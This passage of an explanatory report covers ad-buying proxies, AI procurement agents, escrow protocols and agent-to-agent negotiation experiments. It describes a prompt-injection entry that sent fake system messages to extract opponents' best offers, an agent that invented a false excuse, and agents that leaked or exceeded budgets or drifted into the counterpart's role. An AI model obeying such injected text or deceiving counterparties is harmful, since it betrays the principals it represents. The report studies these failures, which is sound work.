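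Software has also done well against fraud, by the industry's own measurements. The industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for impressions that don't represent a legitimate audience, many of them generated by bots. TAG (2023), a body that certifies advertising companies, reported that the US rate had stayed below 1% for three years. Most of the agency holding companies it interviewed said their contracts now included that benchmark. The ANA found invalid traffic in 0.78% of the impressions it studied. These rates leave out bots that the detectors missed, just as the pharmacists' log left out the errors they missed. Still, advertisers had defined what they didn't want, and software filtered out most of what it could recognize.

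### Pages built to pass

The ANA's study also found a much larger problem that the filters let through. The study covered $123 million that 21 advertisers spent between September 2022 and January 2023. Researchers compared the websites in the buying records with a list of about 4,500 "made for advertising" sites. Those sites accounted for 21% of the impressions and 15% of the spending. Every advertiser had bought ads on some of them, spending between 0.13% and 42% of its money there.

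A made-for-advertising site usually has few readers of its own. It buys visitors through clickbait ads on social networks and other websites, and has to earn more from them than it paid. The articles tend to be generic or recycled, ads fill much of the page, and new ads keep replacing old ones.

A site would do this because it gets more impressions from each visit. Suppose a page has four ad spaces that reload every five seconds. A visitor who stays for 30 seconds generates 24 impressions, and each one can be on the screen for longer than the required second. A newspaper page with four fixed ads gets four impressions from a visit of the same length.

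According to the ANA, the sites had good viewability, low levels of invalid traffic and, usually, content that would not embarrass a brand. More of their videos played to the end, often because they started automatically with the sound off. Their impressions were also 25% cheaper than those elsewhere, so they met the criteria of software set to buy cheap, viewable impressions. But the ANA cites an estimate from Jounce Media, a research firm, that ads on these sites were at least 50% less likely than average to get credit for a sale.

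Jounce defines these sites partly by their success on superficial measures such as viewability, so their good scores partly follow from the definition. The more important finding is how much money they took. The ANA also acknowledges that some advertisers, especially those who pay for immediate responses, may find ad space on the sites worth buying.

A person who looked at the sites would not always have spotted the problem either. Jounce found that many of them removed ads for visitors who came directly but filled the page with ads for those who arrived from social media, a search engine or a recommended link, so a cautious buyer who typed in the address would have seen few ads.

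People had set the goals that the software pursued. In 35 interviews for the ANA, the investigations firm Kroll heard that agencies' performance pay often depended on how much they saved the client. Buyers who kept to the budget and met their targets counted as successful. "People have gotten to the point where they confuse efficiency with value," said one person who ran an agency's trading desk. Made-for-advertising sites took 19% of spending in open auctions and 14% in private marketplace deals, though advertisers might have expected those deals to be much safer. A human buyer with the same targets might have bought many of the same impressions.

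Even so, someone should have been checking the websites. In the study, 3,000 sites supplied 86% of all impressions. At $40 a site, checking them all would cost $120,000. The average participant spent about $6 million, so at the average rate about $900,000 went to made-for-advertising sites. A check could miss many of these sites and still pay for itself, although someone would have to repeat it as new sites appeared. But in an ANA survey, only 8% of companies had been tracking their purchases from such sites before the June 2023 report, and fewer than half of the media professionals knew the sites existed.

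### Why the share fell

Some companies had already gone back to choosing their sites. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites it advertised on from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000. Its performance measures did not get worse, and the price of an impression hardly changed. General Motors found in 2018 that its ads had run on more than 800,000 web properties, even though it kept a list of sites to avoid. It tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 approved sites and saw no harm to performance with either. It later reported less invalid traffic and fewer ads on piracy sites.

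These tests suggest that most of the discarded sites added nothing the companies could measure, but they don't show that using the shorter lists led to more car sales or more new bank accounts.

After its 2023 study, the ANA urged members to use "inclusion lists", which name the sites or sellers an advertiser will buy from. The share of spending on made-for-advertising sites then fell steeply among the companies the ANA tracked. The 2024 figure below comes from MediaPost's *Yippee-Ki-Yay, MFA* (2024), and the later ones come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*.

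| Period | Advertisers supplying data | Share of spending on made-for-advertising sites |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 21 | 15% |
| January to May 2024 | 11 | 4% |
| July to September 2025 | 21 | 0.5% |
| January to March 2026 | 66 | 1.1% |

The ANA gives part of the credit for this to inclusion lists, along with better ways of detecting the sites. But several details suggest that the lists were not the main reason, so this doesn't prove that human selection works.

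Many companies already had inclusion lists. In the ANA's survey of September and October 2023, 65% of respondents used them, and most of those respondents also used lists of sites to avoid. Some may have adopted inclusion lists that summer, after the first report, but probably not all did.

The lists were also too long for anyone to have looked at every site. In the third quarter of 2025, the median participant still bought ads on about 26,000 websites and apps. The ANA recommends approving 75 to 100 trusted sellers, each of which may own dozens of sites, so a person can approve a site without seeing it. This is closer to certifying suppliers than to inspecting sites. Names can also mislead, and the ANA warns that *Herald Weekly*, an AI-generated made-for-advertising site, sounds as respectable as a real newspaper.

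In early 2026, the ANA compared the half of advertisers who got the most usable impressions for their money with the other half. The top half bought ads on about 33,000 websites and apps, compared with 67,000 for the bottom half, but spent a slightly larger share of its money on made-for-advertising sites (1.1% against 0.8%). If shorter lists kept these sites out, the top half should have spent a smaller share on them.

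Blocking software is probably a larger part of the explanation, since it can screen thousands of sites at once. After the 2023 report, advertising agencies and technology companies began to offer filters for known made-for-advertising sites. The filters were imperfect at first. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* shows Tropicana ads on a site that met the industry's definition of made-for-advertising. An agency owned by Omnicom had placed them, although Omnicom's media chief had said in December 2023 that his company was weeding such sites out.

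The change in participants matters too. The number supplying data fell from 21 to 11 and later rose to 66, and all of them had volunteered to have their spending examined. Pixalate (2024), a measurement company, estimated the share for the global open market at 10.8% in October 2023 and 9.7% in March 2024. Around the same time, the share for the ANA's 11 volunteers was down to 4%. Pixalate may classify sites differently, but its figures suggest the wider market changed much less than the ANA's group.

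The percentages also cover different things. The ANA's benchmark has included streaming television since December 2024 (ANA, 2024). Television has no made-for-advertising websites, so including it lowers the average slightly. Leaving it out raises the figure for the third quarter of 2025 from 0.5% to 0.7%.

Even so, the share probably did fall a long way among companies that paid attention. People contributed mainly by investigating where the money had gone and changing what advertisers asked for, without returning to checking individual purchases. Trade groups agreed on a definition of a made-for-advertising site, and software could then screen for such sites. In the terms used for the leaflets, people had reopened the specification.

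The new definition is also a proxy, and sellers can adapt to it. A list of known sites can't include brand-new ones, and AI makes such sites cheaper to produce. When the share rose to 1.1% in early 2026, the ANA named "AI slop" as a growing type.

The ANA now counts an ad impression as good if it is measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on a made-for-advertising site. In August, ANA (2026) reported that a record 45.1% of spending went to good impressions in the second quarter. An impression can meet all four conditions even if nobody noticed the ad.

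## How much of a transaction do AI agents carry out today?

By late 2026, AI agents were negotiating small supply deals for several large companies, mostly with people on the other side. People still decided what to buy and found out afterwards whether it was useful. Advertising exchanges have had software on both sides for years, but most of that software is not an AI agent in the sense used here. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that Meta's and Google's automated ad-buying products set bids on their own but did not yet use agents built on language models.

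### Who governs the agents

The Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues work, prepared the report for Australia's AI Safety Institute. The report sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. If a hospital's ordering agent passes a purchase to the hospital's payment agent, the hospital can read both sets of logs and change or switch off either agent.

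Under federated governance, several organizations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries work within one international framework. The hospital and its translation firm would be in this tier if their agents dealt with each other through a marketplace or under a standing agreement. The hospital could inspect its own agent but not the firm's, and it could not reverse a commitment by itself. The agents might also interpret the same word differently without either reporting an error. For example, the firm's agent might fill in an order's "delivered" field when it uploads the files, while the hospital's agent takes the field to mean that the ward has the leaflets.

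In open environments, nobody is in charge. An agent deals with strangers over public infrastructure and has to verify whatever it can.

Most of the uses Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 belonged to the first tier or were cautious cases at the edge of the second. Companies used agents internally for coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program could check the output. The agents they used with outsiders had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook. Few companies had deliberately built systems of agents that coordinate with one another. Coding tools were an exception, since a main agent may hand parts of a job to several other agents.

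Some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time, and the second receives the full original context. This avoids some of the loss that March and Simon described, because the second agent gets the customer's own words and not just the first agent's conclusion. Sharing the full context is easier inside one company than between a buyer and a seller who are each withholding information.

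Reid and colleagues based this account on conversations with people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They thank ten people for these conversations, which is too few to estimate what share of companies do any of this. They also say it was not yet clear what outward-facing work would suit a flexible, highly autonomous agent. Even the startups they knew of mostly sold agents that do narrow jobs.

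### Negotiating with suppliers

The use of AI agents between companies is most advanced in supplier negotiation. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to handle supplier deals at scale, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds that the resulting terms are binding.

The fullest account of how this works is MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which draws on a three-year study of dozens of organizations, though its figures stop at mid-2023. Large companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, which are about 20% of the suppliers but receive 80% of the budget, and give the rest a standard contract. A chatbot that can run 2,000 negotiations at once made it affordable to bargain with these smaller suppliers too.

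Pactum, an Estonian-American company, has a chatbot that negotiates with suppliers for a buyer. People at the buying company first choose the suppliers and decide which trade-offs they would accept, such as paying earlier in return for a discount. The chatbot then negotiates without them, dealing with a person who represents the supplier. According to Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, which reprints a passage from IEEE Spectrum, it might offer the supplier three sets of terms. The supplier accepts one, or the bargaining continues within limits the buyer has set. The language models assemble information but do not write new clauses.

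The agent negotiates, but only within a range that people have approved. The hospital's procurement officer might allow a price between $9,000 and $11,000 and payment after 30 to 60 days, and the chatbot would look for terms within those limits that the translation firm would accept. If the specification asked for a readability score of 60, the chatbot would have no reason to question it.

The chatbot saved Walmart an average of 7% to 10%. Suppliers got earlier payment, better termination terms or a chance to sell more. In follow-up surveys, 67% of them found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. MIT Sloan Management Review also reports larger totals, such as gains of 5% or more on over $7 billion of spending at Walmart International, but those include electronic auctions, in which suppliers can bid against each other without a chatbot.

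Pactum's own figures are harder to use. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026) repeats Pactum's report that it reached agreement with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached and extended payment terms by an average of 35 days. Longer terms help Walmart partly by making suppliers wait for their money, so not all of the benefit is new value. Pactum's *Understanding Agentic AI in Procurement* puts the value generated at 2% to 30% of the negotiated spending, which is too wide a range to be very informative.

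None of these numbers measures whether the goods and services met the buyers' needs. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers who would have to use what the software bought worried about shoddy quality and broken relationships with suppliers. Companies responded by screening suppliers in advance, and Walmart scored them on quality, service and other criteria as well as price. These steps keep people in the specification stage and give them more to do there.

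Some of the conversation also has to happen earlier. In their auctions, Maersk, Walmart and Walker's Shortbread, a Scottish baker, award the business to the winner and don't allow bargaining afterwards. The rule is fair to newcomers, who might otherwise win an auction and then lose the contract because the incumbent offers a late discount. But an account manager who thinks the hospital should not be buying a readability score has to say so before the bidding starts.

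### Looking for an agent on both sides

Humans still negotiated for Walmart's suppliers in August 2026, according to Reid and colleagues, who describe direct bargaining between two agents as a near-term extension. Freight seems closer to that point, because a trucking load is a small, frequent purchase with a market price, and AI companies now sell negotiating software to everyone involved.

Chain, a startup in Nevada, sells a booking agent to freight brokers, who find trucks for companies with goods to move. The agent collects offers, checks the carriers, negotiates within the broker's price limits and enters the booking in the broker's system. FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* reports that customers generally keep people involved in hazardous, specialized or high-value loads, and that early users aim to automate 20% to 40% of routine loads.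 Project44 sells an agent to the companies that ship the goods. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* reports that this agent can either recommend a carrier or award it the work, depending on rules the customer sets. By the vendor's own figures, early deployments cut freight spending by 4.1%.

Hey Bubba is developing an AI dispatcher that negotiates with brokers by phone on behalf of carriers. The company serves more than 2,000 motor carrier fleets, according to *Why the next generation of freight software will act, not just advise*, an article that is close to an advertisement. HappyRobot's agents negotiate with carriers by phone and email for freight operators including DHL and Ryder. Reid and colleagues say these agents largely deal with humans at the carriers for now.

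Two of these products may well have already agreed on a load with each other, but nobody seems to have confirmed a case. The people involved might not know. Chain's chief revenue officer told FreightWaves that carriers "generally think they're dealing with the broker they've always dealt with". If both sides' software writes like an employee, each company could record the deal as one between its AI agent and a person at the other company.

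Elsewhere, most of what exists is a forecast, a proposal or a demonstration. IBM's *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* describes agents for both carriers and shippers that its consultants are proposing to clients. Keelvar's *The Two-sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* claims that most of Keelvar's customers run autonomous sourcing in production, but treats bargaining between machines as the eventual final stage. MIT Sloan's competition included more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, but no real goods were at stake.

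In September 2026, Activant Capital wrote that the industry still lacked a seller's agent that answers a buyer's agent with a counteroffer. Activant invests in this industry, so it has reason to be optimistic, and it cites a forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that agents will intermediate 90% of business buying by 2028. But Activant estimates that only a third to a half of company spending is suitable for agents in the near term, mostly small purchases, routine supplies and software renewals.

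*How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, demonstrates a cautious approach. A guest's agent looks for a room at an imaginary hotel with its own agent. The guest sets the conditions of the purchase, and the hotel submits a sealed bid. Ordinary code, with no language model, then checks whether the two are compatible, so neither side has to reveal its limit to the other. The guest must approve the deal before any money moves.

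### What the new protocols establish

To trade, two companies' agents need to find each other, show whom they act for and use a form of payment both accept. Technology and payment companies have written shared technical rules, called protocols, for these steps. Suppose the hospital buys its leaflets this way, with a $10,000 limit.

| Protocol | What it handles | In the leaflet purchase |
|---|---|---|
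| Agent2Agent (Google) | Lets agents find each other and coordinate work | The hospital's agent finds the translation firm's agent and sends it the job |
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Ties the buyer's authorization to specific limits | The hospital's agent shows that it may spend up to $10,000 on translation |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Lets an AI system complete a seller's checkout | The agent places the order and pays through the firm's checkout |
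| x402 (Coinbase) | Makes payments between machines over the web | The agent sends the money directly, if the parties prefer that to a checkout |

The hospital would not need all four, because the two payment options are alternatives, and a company that already has supplier accounts and purchasing cards might need neither. Activant Capital argues that consumer agents are only now getting what company purchasing departments have had for decades. It points out that businesses have ordered from each other electronically since the 1990s and already have ways to set spending limits and confirm who may approve a purchase.

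Such systems rely heavily on digital signatures. A signature lets the translation firm confirm that someone with the hospital's key approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. This makes it harder for a stranger to order leaflets in the hospital's name, or for the hospital to deny later that it ordered them.

But if the hospital's order specifies a readability score of at least 60, a valid signature proves only that the hospital requested that score. If the firm also signs its delivery, the hospital can confirm that it received exactly the file the firm sent, but that file still lacks the kidney warning. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan make the same point with a travel agent that has permission to book a flight but books one to the wrong airport. They also cite a review of payments between agents, which found that completing a payment was only weakly tied to completing the service.

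### Who decides that the work is done?

One way to tie payment to the work is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to have a program hold the money instead, using Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. It came out in February 2026 and was still a draft in late November.

The hospital would first create a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. After the parties agreed on a price, the hospital would pay it into escrow. The firm would do the work and submit a 32-byte reference to the leaflets, typically a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed, but they can't tell from the hash what the leaflet says or whether it is missing a warning.

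From then on, only the evaluator can approve or reject the work. Approval sends the money to the firm and rejection returns it to the hospital. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, the hospital can get its money back. The hospital can't cancel on its own once it has paid into escrow, which protects a firm that has started translating.

The evaluator can be the hospital itself or a program that runs whatever checks the parties choose. A program that ran only the contract's own tests would release the money for the faulty leaflets. If the evaluator's address belonged to the ward nurse, she could read the leaflets and refuse to release it. The standard permits either arrangement and treats the results as equally valid.

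A nurse in this position could reject an unfit leaflet or waive a term, but she would have trouble renegotiating the terms. The standard has no step for returning submitted work for correction or for paying part of the price. She could reject the whole delivery and have the hospital start another job, or approve it and hope the firm would add the missing line out of goodwill.

In their security notes, Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and that the decision is final, with no dispute resolution. For valuable jobs, they suggest relying on reputation or on a deposit that the evaluator could lose.

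The sample code can also give evaluators a financial reason to approve work. It lets the operator of the escrow program set an evaluator fee as a percentage of the price, and pays it only when the evaluator approves the work. If the fee were 2%, the evaluator of a $10,000 job would earn $200 for approving it and nothing for rejecting it. Auditors, by contrast, are paid even for an unfavorable opinion, though they may then lose the client. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, the developers of one evaluator said they had replaced a proportional fee with a fixed fee per evaluation. They gave small jobs as the reason, but a fixed fee would also remove the incentive to approve if it were paid after rejections too.

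That evaluator was running on a test network and awaiting an outside audit. Another exchange about *ERC-8183* concerns a trial job with a budget of one digital dollar. A participant proposed that the next job deliver a short data file with the verdict "APPROVE", a confidence of 0.85, and a finding that an agent's "health metrics" were within the normal range. The confidence figure would convey some uncertainty, but the rest of the file would be metric evidence about other metric evidence. These jobs are also far smaller than the purchases a hospital makes.

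### The gap that RAILS describes

In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that all these systems depend on a step none of them performs, which is deciding whether the agreed terms were met. They call this step clearing, and their company's protocol is meant to supply it. A payment protocol can move money but can't verify that the service arrived, and escrow can wait for a condition, but somebody still has to determine whether the condition holds.

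The protocol grades the evidence used to check the work. The buyer and seller agree in advance on a minimum grade, which might rule out the seller's own report as a basis for payment. Several checkers then examine the work, and each must declare the evidence it relied on. The protocol gives more weight to checkers with better evidence and doesn't allow a significant payment based on evidence below the minimum. Unlike an evaluator that earns a fee, the organization running the process is supposed to have no stake in the result.

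This would stop some bad payments. If the translation firm's agent claimed without proof that the leaflets scored 88, the hospital could insist on an independent calculation. But the leaflets did score 88, and anyone can confirm that by recomputing the score from the text. The score is therefore excellent evidence by this standard, and the protocol would release the money. Grading the evidence helps the hospital judge how far to trust the score, but the missing warning would still go unnoticed.

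de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan do allow for checkers that judge meaning, including people. They warn that a language model used as a judge may favor longer answers or answers like its own, and that a clever seller could mislead it. So the hospital could require a nurse's opinion, much as it could make her the evaluator under ERC-8183. Nothing in the technology prevents this. But companies first turned to agents for deals too small to be worth a buyer's time, and these are also the deals on which a nurse's time is hardest to justify.

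### Medical billing in the United States

Hospital billing is probably the largest field in which both parties to a transaction already use AI. The hospital submits a claim for payment, and the insurer decides whether to accept it. Much of the software involved consists of predictive models and fixed rules, so the process is closer to an automated exchange of forms than to free bargaining between two AI agents.

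Hospitals can use software to turn a recorded consultation into notes, suggest billing codes and draft an appeal if the insurer refuses to pay. According to survey data from the federal office for health information technology, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, and billing was the fastest-growing use. Insurers use software to check claims and to review requests for treatment in advance (prior authorization). When the National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 health insurers, 84% said they used AI or machine learning in some part of their business.

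Billing codes are a proxy for what was wrong with the patient and what the hospital did about it. If a hospital's software finds more diagnoses to report, insurers can end up paying the hospital more. Some of those diagnoses may be real conditions that a doctor forgot to write down, and others may make the patient look sicker than he was. So a rise in reported diagnoses doesn't by itself show whether the records became more accurate. The software could also cut the cost of handling each claim while raising the total that insurers pay.

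*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee, found that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare denied rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The figures cover patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance program for older Americans. The company was automating parts of its review during those years, but the figures do not separate the effect of the software from the effects of changes in policy, staff or patients.

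People still have the formal power to deny care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review certain treatments in advance, and a clinician must make any decision to deny them. Medicare pays those companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a financial reason to find grounds for denial. Insurers' doctors have also signed denials in bulk, so a clinician's name on a decision is weak evidence that the clinician examined the case.

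Neither party's software represents the patient, so an error may come to light only if the patient objects. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of those. People presumably appealed the stronger cases, so this doesn't mean four-fifths of all the denials were wrong. The data also don't show which of the original decisions involved AI.

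## What happens when agents negotiate with agents?

There are few confirmed cases of AI agents closing deals with each other, so most of the evidence comes from experiments, usually with invented goods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). It let agents trade its employees' belongings, which the employees then had to hand over.

### A week of trading without people

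In December 2025, 69 people in Anthropic's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for a personal agent and gave everyone $100 to trade with. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could intervene, and the agents didn't ask their owners to approve anything. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

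The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each deal had two parties, so participants averaged between five and six deals each. Afterwards, people met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

The man who received the snowboard already owned the same one. His agent had judged his taste correctly from a short interview, but apparently didn't know what he had at home. The snowboard conformed to what he had told the agent but didn't fit his needs. If the agent had asked him about it, he would have seen the problem immediately, without any expertise, from a fact he hadn't thought to mention.

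Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up an excuse for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. The outing went ahead and no harm came of it, but a purchasing agent that did the same for a late payment would be giving a supplier false information in its principal's name.

### What a weaker agent costs

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run decided who got what. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know about the comparison.

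People whose agent was Opus made about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $35 when Haiku was. Across all four runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so each difference was about an eighth of that.

In a survey afterwards, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them.

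Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, even though the survey showed them their results from all four runs. These sellers saw only the final price, whereas someone who sells a ruby herself learns along the way how many others want it. But 28 people are too few to reveal a mild preference, and some may not have cared much about the money. One had told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so a low price may have been a good result for him.

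The market was also unusually friendly. The traders were volunteers dealing with colleagues at the company that made the agents, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. A supplier with a sales target would probably have pressed a weak agent harder.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations over larger sums. They had nine models bargain over the prices of real cars, electronic devices and houses, with each model buying from and selling to every other. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

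DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, paid 7% to 14% less when it bought from three weaker models than when it bought from a copy of itself. The weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect house sales. In this experiment, a better agent was worth more to a seller than to a buyer, whereas in Project Deal it was worth about the same to both.

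Liu, Gu and Song (2026), in *AgenticPay*, tested newer models on 111 bargaining tasks, with goods ranging from used phones to raw materials. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. Part of the buyer's score depended on its share of the gap between them:

Buyer's share = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

Suppose the hospital would pay up to $11,000 for its leaflets and the translation firm would accept as little as $9,000. A price of $10,400 gives the hospital 30% of the $2,000 gap and the firm 70%. Both sides also score higher for reaching a deal quickly, by the same amount in any one negotiation.

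| Model | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.1 | 63.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3 | 61.1 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.9 | 47.6 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 25.2 | 51% |

Sellers scored higher than buyers with every model. These scores don't show whether human buyers would have done better against the same sellers, but a hospital shouldn't assume that two equally capable agents will split the difference.

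### Budgets and secrets

Zhu and colleagues gave their buyers five different budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right decision was to walk away. Some agents bought anyway. Across all budgets, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Some sellers also sold below cost.

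Going over budget breaches written terms, so ordinary software can catch it. A payment system that refuses anything above the limit would have stopped all of these purchases. Without such a system, the two companies might argue over who bears the loss.

A spending limit doesn't prevent another mistake the researchers found. When the budget was above the retail price, some sellers asked for the budget and some buyers revealed it, despite instructions to do so only if necessary. The seller then quoted a price near the budget, and the buyer accepted. Suppose the translation firm normally charges $10,000 and the hospital's limit is $12,000. If the hospital's agent reveals the limit and then agrees to $11,500, the payment passes every automatic check. A procurement officer who knew the usual price would want to know why the hospital was paying more than other customers.

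Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents settling early once an offer is within budget. Part of the gap may also arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it.

Agents can give away secrets to a more determined opponent too. In February 2025, MIT researchers held an online competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, in more than 180,000 negotiations by MIT Sloan's final count. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*), so the entrants competed on their instructions alone.

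One entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means sending text that a model mistakes for an instruction it should obey. It sent its opponents what looked like a system message, which asked them to list three offers, from their opening position to their best and final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answers. The agent was among the best at claiming value for itself, so many opponents evidently complied. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, points out that people would probably recognize such a request as inappropriate. The hospital's procurement officer, for example, would refuse to write down her highest price for an account manager who promised not to look.

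That entry's author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. People in the trade know about the trick, though this doesn't show that the company uses it.

The agents did behave like human negotiators in some ways. One agent had instructions to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness, and its opponents often walked away. Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are too poor for it to leave. A small supplier that depends on one large customer may be in that position.

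### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers ordered from agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Most of the customers' agents did not wait for all the quotes they had asked for, although buyers normally do.

In tests of how the order of offers affected agents' choices, every model strongly favored the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Even GPT-4.1, which did best, picked the first offer in 60% of one set of tests and the third in 13%. A business in such a market gains more by replying quickly than by improving its offer. Accepting the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the others are equally good, so the harm depends on how often a better one arrives later.

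The researchers did measure harm in other tests. They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

Customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer needs and 0 otherwise. The value of a satisfied need is set at twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants empanadas and free parking, and the empanadas cost $12 on average, the value is $24. An $11 order from a restaurant with parking leaves the customer $13 better off. An agent that looked only at price would instead choose an $8 order from a restaurant without parking, which leaves the customer $8 worse off.

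When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted the first offer they received. A marketplace could hold all the offers until a deadline, and changing its rules in this way may be easier than fixing the models.

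The fit term makes this experiment more relevant to the leaflets than a contest over price would be. But the researchers had written down each customer's need and given it to the agent. If a hospital could do that for every leaflet, it would hardly need the nurse.

### Drifting to the other side

A human procurement officer knows which organization she works for, but AI agents can lose track of this in a long conversation, as Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce found in *Echoing*. The researchers call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its own role and takes on its counterpart's.

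In one example, an agent booking a hotel room for a traveler began to talk as if it were the hotel, and even proposed a package. The hotel's agent didn't correct it and eventually accepted the proposal, whereas a human receptionist would have asked what was going on.

Shekkizhar and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents about hotel rooms, cars, industrial supplies and medical advice. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the subject, and the customer's agent drifted more often. The researchers suggest this may be because training data contains more examples of business roles than of customer roles. Drift typically began after seven or more turns.

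About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. A company that counts completed bookings would therefore record every case of echoing as a success. However, an agent that echoes hasn't necessarily made a bad deal, so the echoing rates don't directly measure losses.

GPT-4o detected the echoing. AI judges have biases of their own, including a preference for AI-written text, but people who reviewed 150 of the conversations agreed with GPT-4o 91% of the time. Explicitly telling the agent that it represented only the customer's interests reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. Requiring structured replies at certain points reduced the rate to 9%.

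### One word with two meanings

Structured messages have a weakness too, because the two sides can read a field such as "delivered" differently. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and give the examples of fields labeled "deadline" and "authorised".

Suppose the hospital's agent enters Friday as the deadline because the ward needs the leaflets that morning, and the translation firm's agent schedules the upload for 11 p.m. that day. The software that carries the message can confirm that the field contains a valid date, but not that both sides mean the same thing by it. The firm will record the order as on time, and the hospital will record it as late.

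The word "authorised" could cause a more expensive mistake. The hospital's agent might use it to mean that an officer has approved the budget, so negotiations can begin. The firm's agent might take it as permission to start translating. The firm could then do a week's work that the hospital never ordered before anyone noticed, and each organization could show from its own logs that its agent acted correctly.

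People misunderstand each other in the same way, but an account manager who has dealt with hospitals may think to ask whether "Friday" means the start of the morning shift. An agent could also ask if it had reason to doubt that the word was clear. Reid and colleagues describe the failure as silent because neither agent has such a reason. They also note that an attacker could exploit the difference in interpretation. They don't estimate how often the failure happens, and it would be hard to count because it leaves no error message.

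### What newer models do better

Even the newest models in these experiments came out in late 2025.

| Experiment | Models tested, by year of release |
|---|---|
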